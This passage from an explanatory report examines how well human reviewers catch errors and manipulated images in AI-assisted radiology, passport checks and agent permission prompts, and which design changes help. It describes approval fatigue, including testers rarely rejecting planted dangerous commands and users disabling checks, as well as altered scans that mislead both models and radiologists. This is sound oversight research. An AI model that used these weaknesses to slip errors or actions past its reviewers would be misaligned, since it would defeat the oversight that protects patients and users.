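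An automated detector has an advantage here because its owner can choose how many false alarms to accept. Biometric Update reports that a leading morph detector, which compares two photographs, catches about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one genuine photograph in 100. If one photograph in 1,000 were a morph, about one flag in 15 would be correct. Mei Ngan of NIST suggests running such detectors in the background and investigating the flags afterwards, so that false alarms do not delay travellers.

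Ngan and Grother advise agencies to consider their staff's capacity when setting the threshold. For example, a passport office that receives 5,000 photographs a day and can investigate 20 of them has to keep false alarms below 0.4%. The detector would miss more morphs at that stricter setting, so the limit on human review reduces security even if every investigation is perfect.

Nobody knows what share of images are fake. Ngan and Grother say the prevalence of morphs is unknown, and that the known cases were found through ordinary border and immigration checks. Wang and colleagues warn that a person could use a fabricated X-ray to support an insurance or disability claim, but they did not study real fraud. Fakes are probably more common among scans in disputed claims than among scans a hospital has taken itself. If 10% of the scans in disputed claims were fake, 40% of those a radiologist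 flagged would be fake, which would be a good reason to ask the claimant for the original file.

### Evidence from outside the image

Participants in the experiments on medical images had no earlier scans and only a few details about the patient, such as age and sex. This makes radiologists look worse at catching fakes than they would be with a full record, whereas the warnings and the high share of fakes make them look better. Zhou and colleagues argue that a radiologist would quickly notice if someone had replaced a patient's scan with an entirely different one, because it would conflict with earlier images and notes.

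An altered version of the patient's own scan is harder to catch by comparing it with earlier images. If a forger adds a tumour, the ribs, heart and any old scars still match, and only the tumour is new, as it would be if it were real. Removing a tumour that appears in an earlier scan is riskier for the forger, because tumours seldom vanish without treatment. If the tumour is new, the earlier scans can't reveal that it was removed.

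When a radiologist had missed a fake based on a real scan, Wang and colleagues showed it again beside a real X-ray of the same disease and asked which was fake. The radiologists were right 79% of the time for one model's images and 84% for the other's. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because guessing between two images would already give 50%. The radiologists also knew that exactly one of the two was fake, which a doctor comparing a new scan with an old one would not know.

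Further tests can expose some false images that nobody suspects. A woman whose mammogram shows an added tumour will probably have more scans and perhaps a biopsy. These should find nothing, but she will have gone through great anxiety and needless tests. If the alteration has instead hidden a real tumour, both the AI and the radiologist will clear the patient, and nobody will order the tests that would reveal the mistake. In Zhou's experiment, removing tumours also misled the model more often than adding them.

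Luo and colleagues recommend that journals demand the original, uncropped images, check the data stored with each file and ask reviewers to look for results that make no biological sense. The last check uses the reviewers' expertise, since a biologist who cannot spot a fake western blot may still know that a tumour could not have grown as fast as reported.

Passport offices can avoid most of the problem by taking the photograph themselves, because applicants then can't submit a morph. Hospitals already take most of their own scans, so their main concern is whether anyone has changed the file since. Signed records of an image's origin could help to establish that. An insurer that receives an X-ray of a broken wrist by email has neither safeguard. It can ask for a new X-ray, but if the claimant says the bone healed a year ago, a normal result may prove little.

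## How rarity, workload and loss of skill weaken review, and what it costs

In most of these experiments, people read images for a few hours at most, knew they were being tested, and saw a cancer, a fake or a wrong suggestion every few images. At work, a reviewer may go days without seeing a serious AI error while new images keep arriving. The experiments may therefore overstate how well people review on the job.

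### Rare targets

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching pictures for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

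A leading explanation is that when targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and demand more evidence before they call something a target. Eye tracking supports the first part. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people searching X-rays of baggage look at fewer objects when weapons are rare.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into routine screening at a Boston hospital over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms screened there showed cancer. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 planted mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

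The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers at work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases at work and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference was not statistically significant. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed at work, so those seven were not hard to see.

Rarity may not be the whole explanation. Radiologists who only become stricter about what they call cancer miss more cancers but also raise fewer false alarms. The standard statistical model predicts that this change alone would have cut false alarms to about 10%, not 20%. The radiologists may also have been worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue while at work, perhaps because they were hurried or interrupted. With only 50 cancers, the difference between the predicted and actual rates could also be due to chance.

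*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much stricter about reporting one (Hedges' *g* = 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that the true effect is smaller than the pooled average.

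The effect was also larger when participants were told after each answer whether they were right. Radiologists seldom get such feedback, so Caruso and colleagues think laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem. In one face-matching experiment they cite, the effect appeared only with feedback. So a police officer who never finds out which matches were false may not become stricter or laxer as false matches get rarer.

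Detection seems to get even worse when a particular kind of target is extremely rare. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches by people playing a smartphone game about airport security. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players of a game have little at stake, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites an experiment that found the prevalence effect in US airport screeners too, and says that the effect has proved hard to reduce.

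For someone who checks an AI's output, the rare target is the AI's mistake. In the earlier example of an AI that is wrong on 5% of images, the reviewer corrects 300 errors in 10,000 images and misses 200. Suppose a better AI is wrong on only 1%, and the reviewer catches 40% of its errors instead of 60% because they are rarer. The reviewer then corrects 40 errors and misses 60. Patients are better off with the better AI, but the same amount of reviewing prevents far fewer errors. The drop from 60% to 40% is a guess, because the experiments measured how well people find rare targets, not how well they catch rare AI mistakes.

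### Long watches

A guard who monitors camera feeds can also miss a target that comes and goes while the guard's attention is elsewhere. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer step round a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed about one in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

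A radiologist's task is easier in one respect than the task in early vigilance experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those experiments used fleeting signals, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the reader moves on. But a reader whose mind has wandered may move on before finding the target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that were present either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributes most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention.

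Software that raises an alert when it detects a weapon can spare a guard much of the work of watching camera feeds. The guard then has less reason to look at the feeds between alerts, and is less likely to notice a gun the software misses.

### Approval fatigue

With a human in the loop, nothing happens until the person answers, but people who click "approve" again and again stop looking closely at what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

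Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, can ask its user's permission before each command. Users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the whole plans it presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). People may look harder at requests that are rarer and more important, although plans may also need changing more often than commands.

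Users could approve 97% of requests without being careless, because if only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. One permission request in each session showed an obviously dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

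An automated checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers rejected only six of the 116 that it let through. They would have rejected about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's, so they were especially weak at catching the commands it missed.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since it was announcing that the automated checker would replace manual approval by default. The testers had no real project to protect, and the commands were text, which many people find harder to judge than a picture. Some agents operate a computer by reading images of its screen and also ask for approval, but comparable figures for them are hard to find.

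Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about a type of command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. An organisation that asks for too many approvals may therefore get fewer real checks than one that asks for a few.

A hospital can use approval rates to detect the problem if it knows how often its AI is wrong. If reviewers accept a share *a* of all outputs and the AI's error rate is *e*, their catch rate cannot be higher than:

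(1 − *a*)/*e*

Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, gave Knowable Magazine the example of a radiologist who accepts 99 of every 100 results from a tool that is 95% accurate. That radiologist catches at most 20% of the tool's errors, and fewer if any of the rejected results were correct. Kottler would talk to such a radiologist.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also become worse at reading images if the AI does much of it for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the live video.

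*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI software in late 2021. After the introduction, the software was on or off depending on the date. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 endoscopists were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

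The researchers suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. That would weaken human review, because reviewers need to read images well on their own to catch the AI's mistakes.

But the study was observational and compared different patients at different times. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for people on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Endoscopists may have hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the statistical adjustments missed. The researchers had no data on how long each inspection took, so they could not check whether endoscopists had hurried.

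Detection rates fell most at two centres that had started with higher rates, which could happen by chance if their earlier rates had been unusually good. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Margaret Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the result may not apply in the US because detection was low compared with the US target of 35%.

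In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a different interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Endoscopists who can rely on AI to spot growths may practise that skill less and give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let endoscopists lose the skills they need to work without AI. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the matter.

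A Norwegian trial has since found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Norwegian figures count patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so only changes within a row of this table are comparable.

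| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

During the same three months, the Polish endoscopists found adenomas in a larger share of patients with AI than without it, but the share with AI was no higher than before the software was introduced. A trial limited to those months would have shown a gain of about three percentage points from AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in earlier trials may have appeared because endoscopists in the comparison groups had already been using AI.

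Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish endoscopists were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore be temporary, more like a lapse in attention than a lost ability. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest effect. For experienced endoscopists, its confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced endoscopists did few colonoscopies in the last phase, and they had gained more than a year of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

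A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this finding a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues caution that endoscopists' skills can change over three years for other reasons.

Trainees may be at greater risk, because they are still learning the skill. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* notes that when AI moves an urgent scan to the top of the list, the alert suggests what is wrong before the trainee has looked. A hospital might see no harm from this for years, until the radiologists who learned without AI retire.

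### Delay

Review takes time, and someone often has to wait for it. The wait can be much longer than the review itself. For a single reviewer, with cases that arrive at random and vary widely in length, the average wait before a case gets attention is:

*s* × *u*/(1 − *u*)

Here *s* is the average time per case and *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If each case takes a minute, the average wait is four minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 19 minutes at 95% and 99 minutes at 99%. Adding even a short check to the work of radiologists who are already very busy may therefore delay everyone's results considerably.

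*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a simulation in which letting AI reorder the queue cut the average reporting delay for critical findings on chest X-rays from 11.2 to 2.7 days. In another simulation, average reporting times fell, but the longest could rise unless the system had safeguards. A patient whose urgent scan the AI wrongly ranks as routine may wait longer than before. The review also cites a 2024 European survey in which 47.2% of respondents expected AI to increase the total reporting workload.

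### The price of one catch

Suppose an organisation has people review one million images a year for one minute each. That takes about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for about ten full-time staff. If ten of the images are manipulated and reviewers catch 45% of those, the rate at which Wang's radiologists identified fake X-rays, they catch 4.5 a year, or one for about every 3,700 hours of review.

Even that may be too optimistic, because reviewers who rarely see a fake would probably catch fewer. If the catch rate fell to 10%, they would catch one manipulated image a year in 16,700 hours of review. If it stayed at 45% but reviewers raised false alarms at the same rate as Wang's radiologists, and each investigation took ten minutes, the time per catch would rise to about 6,500 hours.

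Including the AI's ordinary mistakes changes the result greatly. If the AI is wrong on 1% of the images and reviewers catch 40% of those errors, they correct about 4,000 ordinary errors a year as well as the 4.5 manipulated images. The last two rows of this table also count wrong overrides.

| What the sum includes | Errors corrected | Errors added | Hours per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated images only | 4.5 | Not counted | 3,700 |
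| Ordinary errors as well | About 4,000 | Not counted | 4.2 |
| Wrong overrides of 0.2% as well | About 4,000 | 1,980 | 8.2 |
| Wrong overrides of 0.5% instead | About 4,000 | 4,950 | None: review adds errors |

Manipulated images hardly affect the last three rows, so ordinary errors should mainly determine whether an organisation with these figures reviews everything. Any manipulated images that reviewers catch are a bonus. The wrong-override rate matters most, because if it rises from 0.2% to 0.5%, reviewers do more harm than good unless the errors they correct are worse than the ones they add.

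The calculation also treats the whole minute as time added by review. If a radiologist would have read the scan anyway, checking the AI's answer adds only a few seconds. Review adds the full minute when an organisation hires people to check a system that could otherwise run alone, or keeps a second reader it could otherwise do without. The Swedish trial, with 44% fewer readings, suggests how much of radiologists' time can depend on that choice. At 20 minutes per scan, radiologists could read 50,000 complex scans for waiting patients in 16,700 hours.

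### Whether one catastrophe would justify the expense

Defenders of human review reply that an average cost per catch is the wrong measure, because one prevented catastrophe may justify the whole expense. If reviewing everything costs *K* a year, a catastrophe would do harm worth *H*, and reviewers would stop it with probability *c*, then review pays for itself on this ground alone when the yearly chance of a catastrophe is above:

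*K*/(*cH*)

At a hypothetical $100 an hour, the million reviews cost about $1.7 million a year. If a catastrophe would cost $1 billion and reviewers would stop 45% of such cases, review is worthwhile even if a catastrophe would otherwise happen only once in 270 years. Few organisations could be confident that their risk is lower.

This argument is strong where a single image can do enormous damage, for example if a false picture of a missile launcher could set off a military strike. It is weaker for mammograms, where each wrong result harms one patient and the total harm grows with the number of errors. It also depends on how often reviewers would catch an event they may never have seen. If they stopped only 5% of such cases, as the testers did late in their sessions, the catastrophe would have to happen about once in 30 years for review to be worthwhile.

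The organisation also has to compare review with other uses of the same money. With 16,700 hours, it could spend 20 minutes on each of the 50,000 images that could do the most harm, long enough to find out where a file came from. Reviewers would be much more likely to stop a manipulated image among those 50,000, but nobody would look at the other 950,000.

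## Whether better design makes review work

One way to improve review is to give reviewers fewer images and more time. Most other proposals change what reviewers see, when they see it, or how their employer checks their work. A remedy has to match the cause of the failure. Making a radiologist defer less to the AI, for example, will not help if the scan is a convincing fake.

### Reading the image first

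The easiest remedy is to have reviewers read the image before they see the AI's answer. A radiologist who has already found a suspicious spot has a reason to question the AI if it reports nothing wrong.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan and colleagues tested this. Six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first alone, then with an AI's recommendations, and finally with the recommendations and heatmaps (coloured explanation maps). Without telling the radiologists, the researchers made 30% of the recommendations wrong but plausible by shifting them one category on a scale like BI-RADS. The radiologists saw the AI's answer before reading the image in half of the altered cases and after reading it in the other half.

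| | AI alone | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer first: radiologist followed the wrong advice | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| Radiologist's reading first: radiologist revised it towards the wrong advice | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

Without heatmaps, reading first made a difference of only four cases in 180. Even that may overstate its benefit, because the two rows count different things. The first can include mistakes the radiologists would have made without the AI, while the second counts only correct readings they gave up. On the unaltered mammograms, the radiologists were right 86.2% of the time when reading alone. If their first readings of the altered cases were equally accurate, they gave up about 39% of the correct ones.

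In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane still advises radiologists to form their own reading first. The researchers also suggest that radiologists write it down before opening the AI's answer. Radiologists can still change their minds afterward, but the written reading lets a hospital see when they did or send every disagreement to a colleague, although the experiment tested neither.

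### Why heatmaps helped in one experiment and not another

Heatmaps roughly halved both rates. The least experienced radiologists benefited most. When wrong advice came first, they followed it in 20.0% of cases instead of 41.7%. The most experienced still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases. The benefit was smaller after statistical adjustment. The odds of following advice that came first fell by 44%, which would lower the rate from 36.1% to about 24%.

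A much larger experiment found almost no protection. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a random half of them saw heatmaps with the AI's predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. According to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older.

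Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives their accuracy with it.

| AI model | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models cost the clinicians 11.3 percentage points, and the heatmaps recovered 2.2 of them, a gain that was not statistically significant.

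The two groups of readers had different skills. Breast radiologists look at suspicious spots on mammograms every day, so they can check whether a coloured area contains one. Many of the Michigan participants were not specialists in reading X-rays, and they had to infer more from their heatmaps. If a map highlighted areas of low bone density, for example, the clinician had to realise that the model was estimating the patient's age. Two-thirds of the Michigan participants did not know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics.

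The AI's errors also differed between the Milan and Michigan studies. In Milan, the researchers altered the AI's recommendation. If the heatmap still came from the unaltered model, it could highlight a real tumour beside a category that was too reassuring, which would be a useful clue. When a model really misses a tumour, the heatmap may not highlight it. The Michigan heatmaps came from models that relied on the wrong features, which is closer to how an AI fails in practice.

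Finally, every Milan radiologist used heatmaps in the last phase, on mammograms they had already read twice, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from growing suspicion of an AI that was so often wrong. The Michigan researchers assigned heatmaps at random, so their study is stronger evidence on whether heatmaps themselves protect clinicians, at least those who are not imaging specialists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* also found little extra benefit from heatmaps for specialists. Thirty-five neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and heatmaps, but the increase from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

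Repeating the Milan experiment with the phases in random order would show how much of the effect came from practice. Pesapane himself is wary of heatmaps, writing that a map indicates "where, not why" and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

### How the AI's result is shown and stored

Radiologists may worry about leaving a record that they disagreed with the AI, and the juror experiments suggest that this worry is reasonable. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the record changes what radiologists decide. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays on four occasions and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The AI was a sham that called 4 of the cancers normal and 8 of the healthy patients abnormal, and was right about the rest.

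In one session the researchers said that they would delete the AI's results, and in two others that they would keep them. In one of the sessions with kept results, the software also drew a box around any area that it called suspicious. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had partly guessed the purpose of the experiment. The results for the other five, on the cases that the AI got wrong, were:

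| Condition | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI results kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI results deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI results kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

These four cancers were easy to find, since radiologists working alone missed almost none of them. With the sham AI, they missed between a fifth and a third. The best display prevented less than half of the additional misses.

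The only statistically significant improvements were that the box reduced missed cancers and deleting the results reduced false alarms. The box can only have helped indirectly, because the software drew no boxes on the cancers it called normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes save radiologists effort on the suspicious images and leave them more attention for the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, and each session had only 20 readings of cancers the software called normal, so the drop in the miss rate from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to two or three readings.

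Deleting the AI's answer also destroys the evidence of how often reviewers correct it. A hospital could keep the answers in a separate audit file instead of the patient's record. Radiologists might then worry less about contradicting the AI, though perhaps not if they think a court could obtain the file.

Developers can also change how readily the software marks an area. Taib and colleagues recommend that developers focus on avoiding missed cancers, because the readers in their experiment dismissed many false marks. The radiologists in Bernstein's experiment did not, so this advice may not suit every group of readers. Extra marks also take time. AuntMinnie reported that readings in Taib's experiment took a median of 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

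Another idea is to tell radiologists how reliable the AI's answer is for each image. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes such a system for mammograms, with a sensitivity of 93%. Of the women it helped to clear, 94.6% had no cancer. In ordinary screening, fewer than 1% of women have cancer, so clearing everyone would be right more than 99% of the time. The test set must therefore have contained far more cancers than usual. Neither figure shows whether radiologists corrected more of the AI's mistakes. According to RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, Jessie Gommers and colleagues are developing ways to predict when the AI is uncertain, and testing whether radiologists should see its output at once or only on request.

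### A second reader who cannot see the first answer

Breast-screening programmes have long used two readers, and some let the second see what the first decided. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared showing and hiding the first reader's decision among 1,119,191 women in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see the decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader had not recalled her, hiding the decision made no difference.

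Agreement matters because disagreements go to arbitration, where a third reader or a group decides. If the second reader goes along with a doubtful recall, the case doesn't get that further review. After arbitration, screening centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader could not see the first reader's decision and 4.16% when they could, and found cancers at about the same rate. Some of that gap probably reflects differences between centres, because first readers also recalled fewer women where their decisions were hidden, although they had no earlier decision to influence them.

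Seeing a colleague's decision had a much smaller effect than the AI had in the mammography experiments, and it influenced readers only when the colleague had decided to recall the patient. In Taib's experiment, however, the AI did the most harm when it marked nothing. A hospital therefore can't assume that radiologists will disregard an AI's all-clear as easily as a colleague's.

Independent reading does find more cancers. In a series of 99,013 mammograms described in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first readers found 616 cancers. Second readers, who could not see the first result, found another 82 and recalled 530 women who did not have cancer. Each extra cancer found therefore required about 1,200 second readings and came with six or seven needless recalls. At 30 seconds per reading, 1,200 readings would take about ten hours.

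The AI can be one of the two readers of a mammogram. Brancato, Magni and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading* and found that an AI working independently as second reader raised sensitivity without reducing specificity. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* that a British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is now testing whether AI can replace the human second reader.

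If the radiologist never sees the AI's answer, the AI can't influence the reading. But the arbiter usually does see it, and may defer to it. In an earlier invented example, the radiologist caught 65% of the AI's errors, partly because seeing the AI's answer led the radiologist to abandon 10% of correct readings. With the answer hidden, the radiologist disagrees with the AI in 72% of the cases it gets wrong. But if arbiters side with the radiologist in only 90% of those disagreements, the catch rate is 65% again.

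The system also has to hide the first answer from reviewers, rather than rely on them not to look. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that UK reporting systems let second readers choose to see the first reader's decision.

### Planted test images

Airports plant false threats to keep baggage screeners alert. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and tells screeners who spot it that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require this, and that airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats. They warn that some of the images look unrealistic. A screener might then learn to recognise the tests instead of the weapons.

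Experiments support the basic idea. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. Adding 50 displays with feedback, either scattered among the others or in one batch, reduced misses without increasing false alarms. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common, rather than from the feedback.

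In a later experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the planted displays mainly helped them find whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. Eye tracking showed that the students looked more at shapes resembling that letter but did not inspect more of the display. Planted tests therefore make people better at finding what the tests contain but help little with anything else.

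For oversight of AI, the planted item would be a wrong answer from the AI, such as an all-clear beside an old mammogram from a woman who had cancer. If a hospital planted one for every 200 real cases, a radiologist who reads 10,000 mammograms a year would see 50 planted errors, which would add 0.5% to the workload. The hospital would have to remove each one before it could affect a patient's care. A school that planted false weapon alerts would need to be even more careful, because a cancelled alert in Baltimore County still led to an armed response.

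### Auditing the AI locally

Reviewers who get used to an accurate AI may not notice when it gets worse. Hall quotes an editorial on Taib's experiment in which Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns of this. An update to either the AI or the mammography machine can change how well the AI performs, and even experienced radiologists might overlook the change. She advises each hospital to test its AI regularly on a separate set of images that represents its own patients.

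A fixed set of images is especially useful after an update, because the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same images and look at every answer that changed. Estimating the miss rate takes many cases. If the AI misses 15 of 100 known cancers, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 23%. A programme that finds six cancers per 1,000 women would have to screen about 17,000 women to find 100 cancers, and it would still need follow-up to add the cancers that screening missed.

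Audits reduce the number of errors that reach reviewers and can warn them which errors to expect, but audits don't make anyone look more carefully. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies give reason to doubt that people and AI reliably catch each other's mistakes, so a hospital also needs to audit the two together.

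### Signed records of an image's origin

A digital signature can reveal that someone has altered a file even if the alteration is invisible. When a scanner or camera saves an image, it calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs the code with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can later check the signature, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed. DICOM, the standard format for medical scans, supports such signatures. A standard called C2PA does the same for photographs and can also record edits.

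The signature check works equally well on a perturbation that misleads only the model and on an added tumour that would mislead any radiologist. It doesn't rely on a reviewer seeing the change, but someone still has to decide what to do when an image fails. Genuine images will often have an invalid or missing signature, because ordinary software resizes pictures and strips out their records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of genuine X-rays have no valid signature and that no fake has one. Among 100,000 X-rays with 100 fakes, the check would flag every fake and about 5,000 genuine images, so one flag in 51 would be correct, compared with one in 170 for Wang's radiologists.

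A signature shows that a particular device saved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the image shows what it is supposed to show. A patient can photograph a picture on a screen, or someone else's rash, and the phone will sign the result. An attacker who controls the scanner or steals its key can sign a fake. Signatures are most useful for scans that a hospital takes itself, and less so for photographs that strangers send in. They also do nothing about the AI's ordinary mistakes on genuine images.

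### Which failures the remedies address

| Remedy | Ordinary AI errors | Manipulations that mislead only the model | Images that mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the image first | Little effect in the Milan experiment | Should help, but little tested | No help |
| Heatmaps | Mixed results | Little tested, and the map may be false | No help |
| Independent second reader | Finds more cancers | Should help, but little tested | Little help, since both see the same fake |
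| Planted tests | Reduce misses of similar targets in the laboratory | Might help if the tests resemble the attack | Might only make reviewers more suspicious |
| Local audits | Reveal where the AI is weak | Little help against new attacks | Little help against new attacks |
| Signed records | No help | Reveal changes made after signing | Reveal changes made after signing |

The remedies with the best evidence all address ordinary errors. Independent reading is promising against manipulations that mislead only the model, but largely untested.

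No well-tested method makes reviewers reliable when an image misleads people as well as AI. Training has had mixed results, and other changes to how people view the image still leave them with the same false evidence. An organisation that faces this threat has to rely on signed records, images it takes itself or evidence from outside the image. Reviewers can help by following up that outside evidence, but few if any experiments have measured how often they succeed.

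### Measuring reviewers' performance

An organisation can measure its own catch rate instead of guessing it from experiments on other people. Pesapane suggests noting every disagreement between radiologist and AI, and after a year the notes would show where the tool tends to fail. But the notes alone can't give the catch rate, because they leave out the errors that the radiologist accepted. To find those, the organisation also has to check a random sample of the cases in which the two agreed.

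Suppose a hospital's AI reads 10,000 scans and the radiologists override 400 of its answers. The hospital establishes the correct answer for all 400, using later tests or specialists who can't see what the AI or the radiologist said, and finds that the AI was wrong in 210 cases and right in 190. It then checks 1,000 of the 9,600 answers that the radiologists accepted and finds 15 errors, which suggests about 144 errors among all 9,600.

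| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate | (210 + 144)/10,000 | 3.5% |
| Catch rate | 210/(210 + 144) | 59% |
| Wrong-override rate | 190/(10,000 − 354) | 2.0% |
| Error rate after review | (144 + 190)/10,000 | 3.3% |

The radiologists catch well over half of the AI's errors, but review hardly changes the total number of errors because they add 190 of their own. Gaube and colleagues make a related distinction between detecting the AI's errors and synergy, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. A hospital that measured only the catch rate would miss the added errors and might encourage more of them, because radiologists can raise their catch rate by overriding the AI more often.

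The sample of accepted answers is the main source of uncertainty. Finding 15 errors in 1,000 is consistent with a true rate of 0.9% to 2.5%, so the catch rate could be from 47% to 71%. Where errors are rarer, the hospital would need a much larger sample, and planted errors become more practical. If radiologists caught 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would plausibly be between 39% and 78%. If they caught 120 of 200, the range would narrow to 53% to 67%. Few radiologists would see 200 planted errors in a year, so the hospital would have to pool their results.

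If radiologists record their own reading before they see the AI's answer, the hospital can also count how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* calculated its 7% figure this way. A high rate would be a reason to hide the AI's answer or send disagreements to arbitration. If the radiologists had usually made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its answer, hiding the answer would not help, and the hospital would need a reader or a test that fails on different cases.

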